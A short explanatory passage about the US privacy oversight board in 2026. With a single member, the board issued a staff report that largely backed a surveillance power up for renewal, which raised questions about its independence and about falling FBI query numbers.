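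A watchdog can also keep publishing after losing its independence. In April 2026, shortly before a major surveillance power was due to expire, the privacy board's staff issued a report that largely praised it. The board still had only one member, Williams, who also published an article urging Congress to renew the power, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The staff warned that the FBI might be searching the collected messages for information about Americans too rarely. Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

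The warning might be correct, since a steep fall can be a sign that agents are missing threats or that they are obeying the rules. The board's spokesperson pointed out that in October 2024, before the dismissals, the full board had adopted the policy for issuing staff reports without a quorum. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the report "a BethCLOB report". If Democrats had still been on the board, readers could have seen whether they signed the report or dissented.
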